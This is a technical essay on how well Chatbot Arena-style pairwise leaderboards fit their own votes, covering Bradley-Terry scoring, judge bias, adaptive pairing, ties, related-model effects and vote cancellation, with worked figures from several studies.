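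The lower figure for 2025 can be explained by fewer votes per pair, so it doesn't mean that voters had become more independent. A shared disturbance adds more excess variance when a pair has more votes, and the older log has about 430 decisive votes per pair, compared with about 90 in the newer release. If each pair's actual win rate typically differed from the predicted one by 2 percentage points, the figure would be about 1.69 in the older data and 1.14 in the newer, very close to what Bakshi and colleagues found.

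A disturbance of this size has two possible explanations. Votes on the same pair may have a correlation of about 0.0016 because they share some passing circumstance, such as a fault in one model's software. Or the votes may be independent, and the Bradley-Terry scores may be 2 points off for a typical pair. We can't distinguish the two from vote totals alone. The next section covers related models, where the scores are off in a systematic way.

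On either reading, the check is limited for close pairs. Two models 10 points apart should split their votes 51.4 to 48.6. If disturbances of 2 percentage points follow a bell curve, the lower-ranked model would come out ahead in about a quarter of such pairs, even with unlimited votes and a correct ranking.

### One judge for every comparison

When one automated judge makes every judgment in a dataset, a preference that other judges lack can affect them all. Collecting more judgments from the same judge will measure that preference more precisely but won't average it out.

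Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena. Three judge models scored each match under five wordings of the instructions. Messing took the average over all 15 combinations as the true value, then checked how often an ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained it. The intervals contained it about as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

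The reason is clear from the variance of the average. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{match}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{W}$$

for $N$ matches, $J$ judges and $W$ wordings. Ordinary intervals include only the first term. As $N$ grows, this term shrinks towards zero and the other two stay where they are, so the interval closes in on the wrong number.

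Even a small offset can make an ordinary confidence interval unreliable when there are many matches. If one judge's long-run result differed from the panel's average by 1.3 percentage points, the interval would contain the panel's average about 94% of the time with 100 matches, 78% with 2,000 and only 24% with 10,000.

"True value" here means the average opinion of three particular judges, who could all be wrong in the same way. Someone who only wants to know what one judge prefers can use the ordinary interval. Messing's corrected interval allows for new judges and wordings. It contained the panel's average at least 95% of the time, and more often than necessary at large sample sizes.

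Messing also compared the judges with the human votes on the same matches, which gives some evidence from outside the panel. When the judges rated answers on a five-point scale, averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with the human voter from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they picked the better answer directly, averaging raised it only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

Another of Messing's calculations shows how differently human votes and a single judge behave as data accumulate. Imagine a developer who submits 27 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. The table gives the expected gain from luck, in points on the Elo-style scale:

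| Source of the scores | Median of 163 matches per model | Projected to 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five wordings | 32 | 7 |

Most of the gain disappears as human votes accumulate, but most of it remains with a single judge, because the developer can keep looking for a variant that suits that judge.

A held-out check can't detect a judge's bias if the same judge also decides the held-out comparisons. A better test is to fit the scores to one judge's verdicts and measure how well they agree with another judge's. This still misses any bias that both judges share.

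### Models that share their random numbers

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment at random, with probabilities that it calculates from the text so far. Normally, each model in a comparison uses its own random numbers, so one may do better on a prompt just by luck. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when both models use the same random numbers, so that two identical models always write identical answers.

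The simplest case is a prompt with one good and one bad answer. Say the better model gives the good answer 50% of the time and the worse model 40%. With separate random numbers, the better model wins when it gives the good answer and the other doesn't, which happens in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of comparisons. With shared random numbers, and the kind of sampling that Corvelo Benz and colleagues assume, the better model gives the good answer whenever the worse one does. It therefore never loses:

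| | Separate random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Better model wins | 30% | 10% |
| Worse model wins | 20% | 0% |
| Tie | 50% | 90% |
| Better model's share of decisive votes | 60% | 100% |
| Better model's share, with ties as half a win | 55% | 55% |

The same two models can have a head-to-head win rate of 60% or 100%, depending only on how they draw their random numbers. Counting ties as half a win removes the difference in this case.

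Rankings can change as well. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts. They rank the models by average win rate, which here means the share of all comparisons that a model wins, so a tie counts for no more than a loss:

| Model | Good answer to first prompt | Good answer to second prompt | Average win rate, separate | Average win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
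| A | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

The ranking is C, B, A with separate random numbers and A, C, B with shared ones. More data would not make the two rankings agree, because both are based on exact long-run rates.

A head-to-head check would have shown which ranking is right here. With either kind of random numbers, A wins more often than it loses against both rivals, and C does the same against B. The first ranking agrees with only one of these three pairs, while the second agrees with all of them. The second also matches how often the models give the good answer (70% for A, 69.5% for C and 69% for B). The first ranking goes wrong because it treats a tie like a loss, which penalizes A for tying so often on the second prompt.

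The effect was smaller in an experiment with real models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested three Llama models of different sizes and three compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered 500 questions from Chatbot Arena users with ten sets of random numbers, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Sharing random numbers generally lowered win rates, and it made ties between the largest model and its 8-bit compressed version 24% more common.

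With separate random numbers, these two models had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%, too close to distinguish, so they tied for first place. With shared random numbers, their win rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and only the uncompressed model ranked first. The order of the other four stayed the same. The smallest model's win rate hardly changed, which fits the theory, because very different models write different answers even with the same random numbers.

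This kind of dependence can be useful. In tests with known answers, using the same random numbers to generate two similar models' responses makes the models succeed and fail together, which reduces the noise in the difference between their scores. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same precision this way. The method suits a developer comparing versions of one model. It requires access to each model's word probabilities and, in its basic form, a shared vocabulary, so public arenas can't easily use it for the commercial models that top their leaderboards.

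### Choosing the next pair from earlier votes

A site can save votes by showing fewer comparisons whose result is already clear. The sampling rule that LMSYS described in 2024 draws each pair with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{v}{n+1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of votes the pair already has and $v$ is an estimate of how much its results vary. This is roughly how much one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. If two pairs vary equally, the site draws one with 100 votes about eight times as often as one with 400. LMSYS also concentrated votes on models of similar strength.

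In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the pairwise win rates to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. It helped much less with the scores, which needed 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

This *adaptive pairing* distorts a pooled win rate such as vote-level agreement. For example, if one pair of models is 20 points apart and another is 200 points apart, both ranked correctly, agreement is 64.4% when each pair gets 500 votes. If the site instead gives the close pair 900 votes and the other pair 100, agreement falls to 55.2%, although neither the models nor the ranking has changed. Similarly, a model's raw win rate can fall when the site keeps matching it with strong rivals.

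An analyst who knows how likely the site was to draw each pair can correct for this by weighting each vote by one divided by that probability. In the example, votes on the distant pair would count nine times as much as votes on the close pair, and agreement would return to 64.4%.

The Bradley-Terry likelihood doesn't need this correction as long as the model holds. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, show this by splitting the probability of the whole dataset into two parts:

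$$\prod_{i,j} p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}} \;\times\; \prod_{r} P(\text{pairs in round } r \mid \text{earlier results})$$

In the first part, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that $i$ beats $j$ and $c_{ij}$ is how often it did. The second part describes how the site chose the pairs. Given the earlier results, that choice doesn't depend on the models' true strengths, so the second part is a constant and doesn't affect which scores fit best. The same votes therefore give the same scores whether the site chose the pairs adaptively or at random.

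The argument fails if the choice of pairs depends on something missing from the data. On Compar:IA, for example, users chose some of the pairs themselves, and they may have picked a model because they expected it to do well on their prompt. How the pairs are weighted also matters if the Bradley-Terry model is slightly wrong, because pairs with more votes then influence the fitted scores more. LMSYS therefore weighted its votes so that the scores would describe a setting in which all pairs meet equally often.

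A valid likelihood still doesn't guarantee unbiased scores. Suppose a tester compares two equally good models, A and B, until A wins once, then reports A's share of the votes. The likelihood has the same form as for a fixed number of votes, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is still A's share of wins. But half the time the tester stops after one vote and reports 100%, and the average report is 69% rather than 50%. Hamilton and Tawn use a similar example to explain how adaptive pairing can exaggerate differences. When two strong competitors meet early on, one has to win, and its estimated strength then rises too high because it beat a strong rival. This evens out with enough votes but may not with few.

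### The school essay studies

Exam researchers ran into this problem before anyone ranked chatbots. In *comparative judgement*, examiners compare pupils' work in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a scale. The usual measure of its quality is the scale separation reliability,

$$\frac{V - E}{V}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the estimated scores and $E$ is their average squared standard error. It is supposed to give the share of the variation that reflects real differences. Advocates of adaptive pairing reported very high values, often higher than ordinary marking achieves.

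In 2015, Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, then Cambridge University's exams department, used a simulation to question these values. The abstract of *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that adaptive pairing could produce a reliability above 0.8 even from random data, where no real differences exist. Some researchers objected that the simulation didn't resemble real judging, so Bramley and Sylvia Vitello ran an experiment with 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16.

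In one part of the experiment, 18 examiners compared pairs of essays selected by an adaptive program, with about 14 comparisons per essay. In another, 16 different examiners compared the same essays in random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay. Examiners from the first group also compared nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017), an early report of the experiment, gives a reliability of 0.97 for adaptive pairing, 0.70 for random pairing and 0.82 for the 20 essays.

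The 0.82 isn't directly comparable, because the 20 selected essays may differ from one another more or less than the full 150 do. The 0.70 is a better comparison. The scores from random pairing also correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, for the same essay and for a different one, so the much higher reliability figure did not come with a more valid ranking.

Hamilton and Tawn later re-analyzed the essay data and traced much of the inflation to the way the original study had estimated the scores. They compared the standard deviation of the scores, in log-odds, under different corrections for sparse data:

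| Correction | Adaptive pairing | Random pairing | All comparisons combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | no finite estimate | 1.52 |
| Common default | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Pairwise correction, weaker | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Pairwise correction, stronger | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a correction, random pairing gave no finite estimate because eight essays won or lost every comparison. With adaptive pairing, the estimates were finite but much too spread out. Their standard deviation was 4.60, which implies that an essay one standard deviation better than another should beat it 99% of the time. The figure estimated from the combined data was 82%.

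The pairwise correction adds a small fraction of a win in each direction to every possible pair. In the weaker version, these fractions total 0.3 wins and 0.3 losses per essay. It removes most of the excess spread in the essays' scores, while the default correction on a popular judging platform leaves most of it.

The spread explains why the reliability was so high. A reliability of 0.97 and the original study's standard deviation of 4.65 imply an average squared error of about 0.65. With the same error and the combined data's standard deviation of 1.52, the reliability would be about 0.72, close to the 0.70 from random pairing. This calculation is rough because the standard errors would also change.

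However, the estimator doesn't account for all of the extra spread. The weaker correction still gives a wider spread for adaptive pairing than for the combined data (1.91 against 1.34), and the stronger one seems to compress the scores too much when the pairs are random. Nobody would know in advance which strength to use. Hamilton and Tawn suggest simulating the whole procedure, including the pairing rule, to measure the bias and subtract it. This worked well on simulated data, but they couldn't try it on the essays because the details of the adaptive program were unavailable.

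By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had an average of about 8,000 votes per model, while the exam researchers had about 14 comparisons per essay, so this bias should be small for established models in a large arena. It could still matter for a model that has just joined or for a small specialist arena.

Lee's data also suggest that adaptive pairing has not badly distorted the results of individual Arena pairs. Among pairs that received at least 200 votes, the margin after the first 50 votes had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the final margin, and the margins showed no sign of narrowing. The final margin includes those first 50 votes, which raises the correlation somewhat, and a rank correlation could miss a shift of a point or two. A site can avoid these doubts by pairing models at random for a small share of its votes and keeping those votes out of the fit. Then neither the pairing rule nor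 luck in earlier votes affects the check.

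## Do direct results on Chatbot Arena match the scores?

Several researchers have compared Chatbot Arena's head-to-head results with the win rates that the scores imply. The results mostly agree with the Bradley-Terry order. The implied win rates are typically off by about 2 percentage points, and by more for closely related models, such as a new version and the one it replaces. Most of the votes in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest from July 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's leading models.

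### Four ways to rank the same votes

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ranked models by four methods and checked each ranking against the votes. The methods were Bradley-Terry, Elo, Glicko (a version of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is) and a Markov chain. The Markov chain ranks models by how often imaginary walkers visit them. The walkers move from model to model, usually towards the winner of a match.

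The main dataset has 244,978 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 57 models. The votes are undated, but the newest models are from early 2024. The other dataset, SLAM, comes from a 2023 study of 11 models. It has only 2,858 comparisons, with 501 to 529 per model.

The first test looks for chains in which one model beat a second by majority and the second beat a third. A ranking preserves the chain if it puts the three in that order. For the second test, Daynauth and colleagues fitted each method to 75% of the comparisons and predicted the rest:

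| Method | Chains preserved, Arena | Chains preserved, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

A random order would preserve one chain in six on average, so even 51% is far better than chance. No ranking could reach 100% if the data contain cycles, because a three-model cycle forms three chains and a ranking can preserve at most one of them. The SLAM differences are tiny. All four percentages are consistent with a total of 120 chains, in which case the best and worst methods differ by six chains.

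The prediction score is an F1 score, not the share of votes predicted correctly. Daynauth and colleagues compare the number of wins predicted for a model with the number it got. If a method predicts 50 wins out of 100 and the model wins 60, the score is 2 × 50 / (50 + 60), or 0.91. A method that predicts an even split would therefore score 0.91 on a 60–40 pair without identifying the better model.

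Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's lower Arena score to its overrating of strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But Bradley-Terry's fitted wins match each model's actual wins (the retrodictive criterion), and a random quarter of the votes should contain about the same share of wins as the rest, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation. The cause may instead be how the study fitted Bradley-Terry or handled ties. When Tang and colleagues replayed the votes, Bradley-Terry predicted them about as well as a newer version of Glicko did.

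The Arena data contained 393 three-model cycles. If voters had chosen at random, a quarter of all possible triples would be cycles, or 7,315 for 57 models. Daynauth and colleagues conclude from this difference that the inconsistencies are statistically insignificant, but the test only rules out random voting. It also assumes that every pair of models met, and a triple can't form a cycle if any of its pairs never met. A more useful baseline is the number of inconsistencies we would expect if the Bradley-Terry model were true and the only source of error were the limited number of votes.

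### Disagreement around a loop

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tests the votes against that baseline, using the fact that log-odds add up in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C just as often. Each result has log-odds of 0.405, so A should beat C with log-odds of 0.811, or 69% of the time.

Now suppose A beats C by only 60 to 40. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.405. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sum around every loop has to be zero, so no set of scores can produce all three win rates. This is cyclic disagreement, and it can occur without an upset. Here, all three majorities fit the order A, B, C, so pair-level agreement is 100%.

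To measure the disagreement, Xing finds the scores whose gaps come closest to the observed log-odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. With equal weights, the best gaps in the example are 0.27 for A–B, 0.27 for B–C and 0.54 for A–C. Each differs from the observed log-odds by 0.135. The squared differences add up to one ninth of the sum of the squared log-odds, so the cyclic share is 11%.

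Real votes would show some cyclic disagreement even if the scores were perfect, because chance errors in the win rates don't cancel around a loop. The study has about 203 decisive votes per pair, so a pair's observed win rate typically differs from its long-run value by up to 3.5 points by chance.

Xing starts with 57,477 undated Arena battles among 64 models, removes the 31% that were ties, and keeps pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group has 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes. The test then works as follows:

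1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the votes.
2. For each pair, simulate as many votes as it really had, using the win rate that the scores imply.
3. Calculate the cyclic share of the simulated votes.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and count how often the simulated share is at least as large as the real one.

The real share was 4.2%. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. The p-value was 0.008, so noise alone would rarely produce this much disagreement. The p-value was also 0.008 with a minimum of 200 votes per pair, and it was 0.046 with a minimum of 50.

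The disagreement is statistically clear but small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best Bradley-Terry fit loses 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. For evenly matched models, this corresponds to an error of about 2 percentage points in the implied win rates. The excess variance in the previous section suggested an error of the same size.

Xing proposes limited attention as the cause. Voters easily notice some differences, such as formatting, but miss others that take work to check, such as a subtle factual error. Votes on a pair can then split close to 50–50 even though one answer is much better. If attention varies from pair to pair, the log-odds no longer add up across pairs.

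The votes can't show that this is the cause. Cycles can also come from combining different kinds of prompts, or voters with different tastes. For example, if a third of voters prefer A to B to C, a third prefer B to C to A, and a third prefer C to A to B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Yet every voter is consistent and may have paid full attention. Xing acknowledges that combining votes can produce cycles, and notes that the analysis only covers pairs the site selected. The cyclic share was highest for coding prompts, where checking an answer takes the most work, but with a p-value of 0.088 this is only suggestive.

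When a direct result contradicts the ranking, the direct result can be the better guide to which of the two models people prefer, as one of Xing's theoretical examples shows. In rounded numbers, A beats B by 60 to 40, A beats C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 88 to 12. B has 128 wins in total and A has 120, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is B, A, C, even though A beats B directly.

### Related models

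Bakshi and colleagues looked for pairs of models on which the scores would be wrong in a predictable direction. They used a log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair as different versions of one model (such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4), different sizes within one generation (such as Llama 3 70B and 8B), other models from the same lab, or unrelated models.

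Bakshi and colleagues' simplest check compares two estimates of the log-odds that one model beats another. The direct estimate comes from votes between the two models, and the implied estimate comes from their results against shared opponents. If A has log-odds of 0.9 against C, and B has log-odds of 0.5 against C, the implied log-odds for A against B are 0.4, or a 59.9% win rate. The researchers average the implied log-odds over all shared opponents, giving more weight to more precise results, and require at least three opponents.

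The two estimates use separate votes, so the scores are not tested against the votes used to fit them. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a line fitted to the direct log-odds against the implied log-odds should have a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means direct results are more one-sided than the scores imply.

Bakshi and colleagues also fitted the scores together with a multiplier for each kind of relationship:

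$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

Here $k_{ij}$ is 1 for unrelated models. The two methods gave similar results:

| Relationship | Slope of direct on implied log-odds | Multiplier, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.99 | 1 (reference) |
| Same lab | 1.10 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) |
| Sizes | 1.23 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) |
| Versions | 1.28 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) |

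The 0.99 supports the leaderboard because about 93% of the pairs in the main fit are unrelated. On average, their direct results are as one-sided as their results against other models imply, though individual pairs can be more or less one-sided than that.

For related models, the scores imply win rates that are too close to 50%. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. These rates correspond to gaps of about 105 and 73 points on the Elo-style scale. With this many votes, chance in the direct result can't explain the difference.

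A simple head-to-head check would miss this kind of error, because multiplying a score gap by 1.37 makes the favourite win more often without changing which model is the favourite. Pair-level agreement would not reveal the error, and vote-level agreement would be higher than the scores predict.

Bakshi and colleagues tested several other explanations, including the size of the score gaps. Related models tend to have similar scores, and the slope is also slightly above 1, at 1.08, among unrelated pairs with the smallest gaps. After matching for gap size, the slopes for related pairs were still higher than those for unrelated pairs, by 0.28 for versions of the same model, 0.24 for different sizes of the same model and 0.11 for models from the same lab.

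Timing could also matter, because Arena often pairs a new model with its predecessor just after launch. Giving every model a separate score each week left the multipliers nearly unchanged, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models that joined within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

### Why similar models give clearer results

The most likely explanation is correlated noise. Suppose an answer's appeal is the model's score plus a random part that depends on the prompt and the voter. The better model loses when the other model's random part exceeds its own by more than the difference in scores. If the two models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, much of the random part cancels out and the better model wins more often.

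If the random parts have correlation $\rho$ for a related pair and $\rho_0$ for an unrelated pair, and follow a bell curve, the multiplier is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}}$$

If unrelated models are uncorrelated, the multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. The true correlations are probably higher, since even unrelated models share some training data and methods. Two models that share their random numbers, as in the previous section, are a more extreme case of this correlation.

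A separate dataset, PRISM, supports this account. In it, 1,396 people rated answers from 21 late-2023 models, with two to four answers on one screen. Once each model's average rating is subtracted, ratings of two versions of the same model correlate at 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. The 0.50 figure comes from only two pairs of versions.

In Arena votes from April to July 2025, Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs of models with more similarly worded answers had more one-sided results. Once they took wording into account, the family labels added almost no information, but in votes from June to August 2024, the labels still added some. It's therefore unclear how much of the effect comes from similar wording and how much from other things related models have in common.

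This evidence counts somewhat against the idea that the misfit comes mainly from voters' limited attention. If voters struggled to see the differences between similar answers, votes between related models should be closer to even than the scores imply, but when ties are excluded, they are further from even. Related models also tie more often, though, so the strength of this argument depends on how ties are counted.

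### What ties do to win rates

Ties are common enough to change the results a lot. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% of votes are ties, 17.0% are "both are bad", and the remaining 64.3% are for one of the two models. In the older log that Bakshi and colleagues used, 35% of votes between unrelated models were ties or "both are bad", compared with 43% between two sizes of the same model and 44% between two versions.

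If each tie counts as half a win, two models look closer the more often they tie, even when the decisive votes are just as one-sided. Suppose the better model in each of two pairs wins 65% of the decisive votes. If 35% of all votes on the first pair are ties, the better model's win rate falls to 59.8%. If 44% of all votes on the second pair are ties, it falls to 58.4%.

In log-odds, the second result is about 14% smaller than the first. This is nearly enough to explain why the multiplier for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.19 when Bakshi and colleagues count ties as half wins. They also tried treating a tie as a third outcome, using a model by Roger Davidson. With $d$ as the log-odds of a win against a loss, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

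$$e^{d/2} \;:\; e^{-d/2} \;:\; \nu$$

for a win, a loss and a tie. A pair can then have a high tie rate, through a large $\nu$, and still have one-sided decisive votes:

| Treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Third outcome, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Third outcome, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

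All the multipliers stay above 1. The estimate for versions depends heavily on how ties are counted, but the estimates for sizes and same-lab models change little unless ties count as half wins.

Xing's result also depends on how ties are counted. Counting them as half wins raised the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the result was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with fewer votes. Xing attributes this to dilution, since half wins pull every log-odds value towards zero.

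A comparison of direct results with scores should treat ties the same way in both. If the scores count ties as half wins and the direct win rates leave them out, the direct results will look too one-sided for almost every pair, whether or not the models are related.

### Does the effect hold in later votes?

A release of 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, covering 53 newer models, gave weaker evidence. Among pairs with at least 30 decisive votes, the multipliers were 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for same-lab models. The three multipliers jointly differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004, or 0.008 after allowing for excess variance), but each is uncertain on its own. Among pairs with at least 50 votes, the multiplier for versions was 1.23, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.37.

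We would expect this even if the effect is real, since the newer release has about a thirteenth as many votes. But it would also fit a smaller effect than the one in the older log.

Bakshi and colleagues then tested whether the older multipliers could predict the newer votes. They kept the correction unchanged, fitted scores for the 2025 models using only votes between unrelated models, and predicted the votes between related ones. The corrected predictions were better by 0.14 thousandths of a unit of log loss per vote, with an interval from −2.92 to +1.68. The interval includes zero, so the test was inconclusive. Any gain was tiny compared with the loss of 693 on this scale from giving each model a 50% chance.

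The fixed multipliers also seemed too large. In four tests on later votes, direct results between related models were 3% to 11% more one-sided in log-odds than the plain scores predicted. After the correction, the predictions were too one-sided.

Across all related pairs, a multiplier of about 1.1 best fitted the new data, both in the 2025 release and for models that joined late in the 2024 log. This is lower than 1.37 partly because most related pairs share only a lab, and the effect is weakest for those pairs. At the typical gap between related models, a multiplier of 1.1 moves a predicted win rate of about 62% by only one point. I'd guess the difference is about one point for a typical related pair, but it could be several points for two versions of the same model.

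The correction also has almost no effect on the leaderboard's order. On the 2024 log, it moved the average model by 2.2 points and no model by more than 8. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.9999, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so they largely determine the scores.

### Letting the votes show which pairs are unusual

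Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, took a more flexible approach that doesn't use family labels. Their data, as of September 2024, have about 1.37 million comparisons among 129 models, covering 3,455 pairs. They divide each score gap by a number that depends on how much the two models' performances vary together:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_{ii} + \sigma_{jj} - 2\sigma_{ij}}}$$

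Here $\mu$ is a model's score, $\sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of its performance, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between two models, which the votes determine. A higher covariance makes the denominator smaller and the result more one-sided, as in the correlated-noise explanation.

Ameli and colleagues also let the tie rate vary between pairs of AI models. They start from the Rao-Kupper model, in which voters call a tie when the difference between two answers is below a threshold. The original version uses one threshold for all pairs, but they calculate a threshold for each pair from several numbers per AI model.

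They fitted 30 variants, first to all the data and then to 90% of the data, with 10% held out. The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of votes for each outcome. The two error columns cover different votes, so they can only be compared from row to row:

| Model | Free numbers | Error on fitted votes | Error on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, ties dropped | 129 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
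| The same with covariance | 645 | 17.3 | 30.4 |
| Rao-Kupper, one tie threshold | 130 | 77.3 | 52.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, 10 tie numbers per model | 1,419 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| Rao-Kupper, 20 tie numbers per model | 2,709 | 28.8 | 53.0 |

Adding covariance halved the error on the fitted votes but didn't reduce it on the held-out votes, so most of the improvement probably came from fitting noise. A moderately flexible treatment of ties did help on new votes. That gain disappeared with 20 parameters per model, which isn't surprising because the total number of parameters was then close to the number of pairs.

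Bakshi and colleagues tested the covariance model on their own data and found the same limitation. It predicted new votes barely better than plain Bradley-Terry, and it did worse on pairs they had left out completely. Their own correction added only six parameters and improved predictions in both cases on the 2024 log, though mostly by predicting ties better. Knowing in advance which models are related seems to improve predictions more than adding hundreds of parameters.

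The choice of statistical model made little difference to the ranking. Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 variants, and Kendall's tau between any two of the resulting rankings was at least 0.96, which means the two ordered at most about 2% of AI model pairs differently. The rankings were most stable at the top. All 30 variants used the Bradley-Terry approach and the same votes, so their agreement doesn't rule out a problem that they all share.

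### Checking a new version against the old one

A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly while implying the wrong win rate for a particular pair. This error is most likely for the kind of pair a lab compares when deciding whether to release a new version. More votes against other models won't fix it, because they only make the wrong estimate more precise.

Bakshi and colleagues simulated this decision for 66 pairs of versions and sizes. A new model gets a fixed number of decisive votes, and the aim is to estimate its win rate against the old one. The table shows the typical error in percentage points:

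| Decisive votes | Against unrelated models, plain scores | Against unrelated models, corrected scores | Directly against the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

About 260 direct votes are enough to reduce the error to 3 points. With plain scores and votes against other models, an error of about 2.5 points remains no matter how many votes are collected.

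The simulation assumes that the multipliers from the 2024 log are exactly right. If the true multiplier for a pair is closer to 1.1, the remaining error would be about one point, and indirect votes would do nearly as well as direct ones for the first few hundred votes. Direct votes are still safer because they don't depend on knowing the multiplier.

Direct comparisons can also need fewer votes than the scores suggest. If the scores imply a 55% win rate, Lee's rule requires about 1,050 decisive votes to confirm that the new version is ahead. With a multiplier of 1.37, the true rate is 56.8%, and about 560 votes are enough.

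The lab should compare the new version's share of the raw direct votes with 50%, not with a win rate taken from Arena's default leaderboard, which adjusts for style. If the new version differs mainly in writing longer or more heavily formatted answers, it could win most of its direct votes without gaining any points on that leaderboard.

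## Voters, sampling and fragile positions

A head-to-head win rate averages over everyone who voted on a pair, whatever language they wrote in or topic they asked about. It also depends on which models the site showed them. On Chatbot Arena, the models' scores mostly match these averages, but the averages may still not fit a particular group of voters.

### Votes that cancel out

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* makes the broadest case against pooled rankings. It analyzes 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 Arena models, in 116 languages. One of its main arguments is that most of the decisive votes cancel out, since a vote for A over B offsets a vote for B over A. The paper puts the share of canceled votes at nearly two-thirds in one place and 72.28% in another.

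Both figures are compatible with a perfectly correct ranking. If the better model wins 60 of 100 votes, the 40 votes against it cancel 40 of the votes for it, so 80% of the votes cancel. When the winner of a pair takes a share $p$ of the votes, the canceled share is

$$2(1-p)$$

A cancellation rate of 72.28% means that the more popular model in each pair received 63.9% of the votes on average. A rate of two-thirds would mean 66.7%. Two models 100 points apart should split their votes 64 to 36, so 72% of those votes would cancel even if every voter had the same tastes, because the better model writes the worse answer on some prompts.

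The cancellation figure is more useful for setting a ceiling on agreement. A ranking that sided with the majority on every pair would agree with 63.9% of these votes, and no ranking could do better. Vote-level agreement on this dataset is therefore better compared with 63.9% than 100%.

The paper also claims that the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable, with head-to-head win probabilities of at most 53%. The 53% comes from a 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's website in May 2026, which the paper converts to a win probability using natural logarithms. The standard Elo scale uses base-10 logarithms, which give 57% for the same gap.

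The paper's own fitted scores are much further apart. The first model has 1,144 points and the fiftieth has 876, so on the standard scale the first should win 82% of the votes between them. Another result in the paper confirms that the standard scale is the right one here. The global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in 10.3% of votes. That would be impossible under the natural-log conversion, which turns even the widest gap in the ranking, 277 points, into only a 67% chance.

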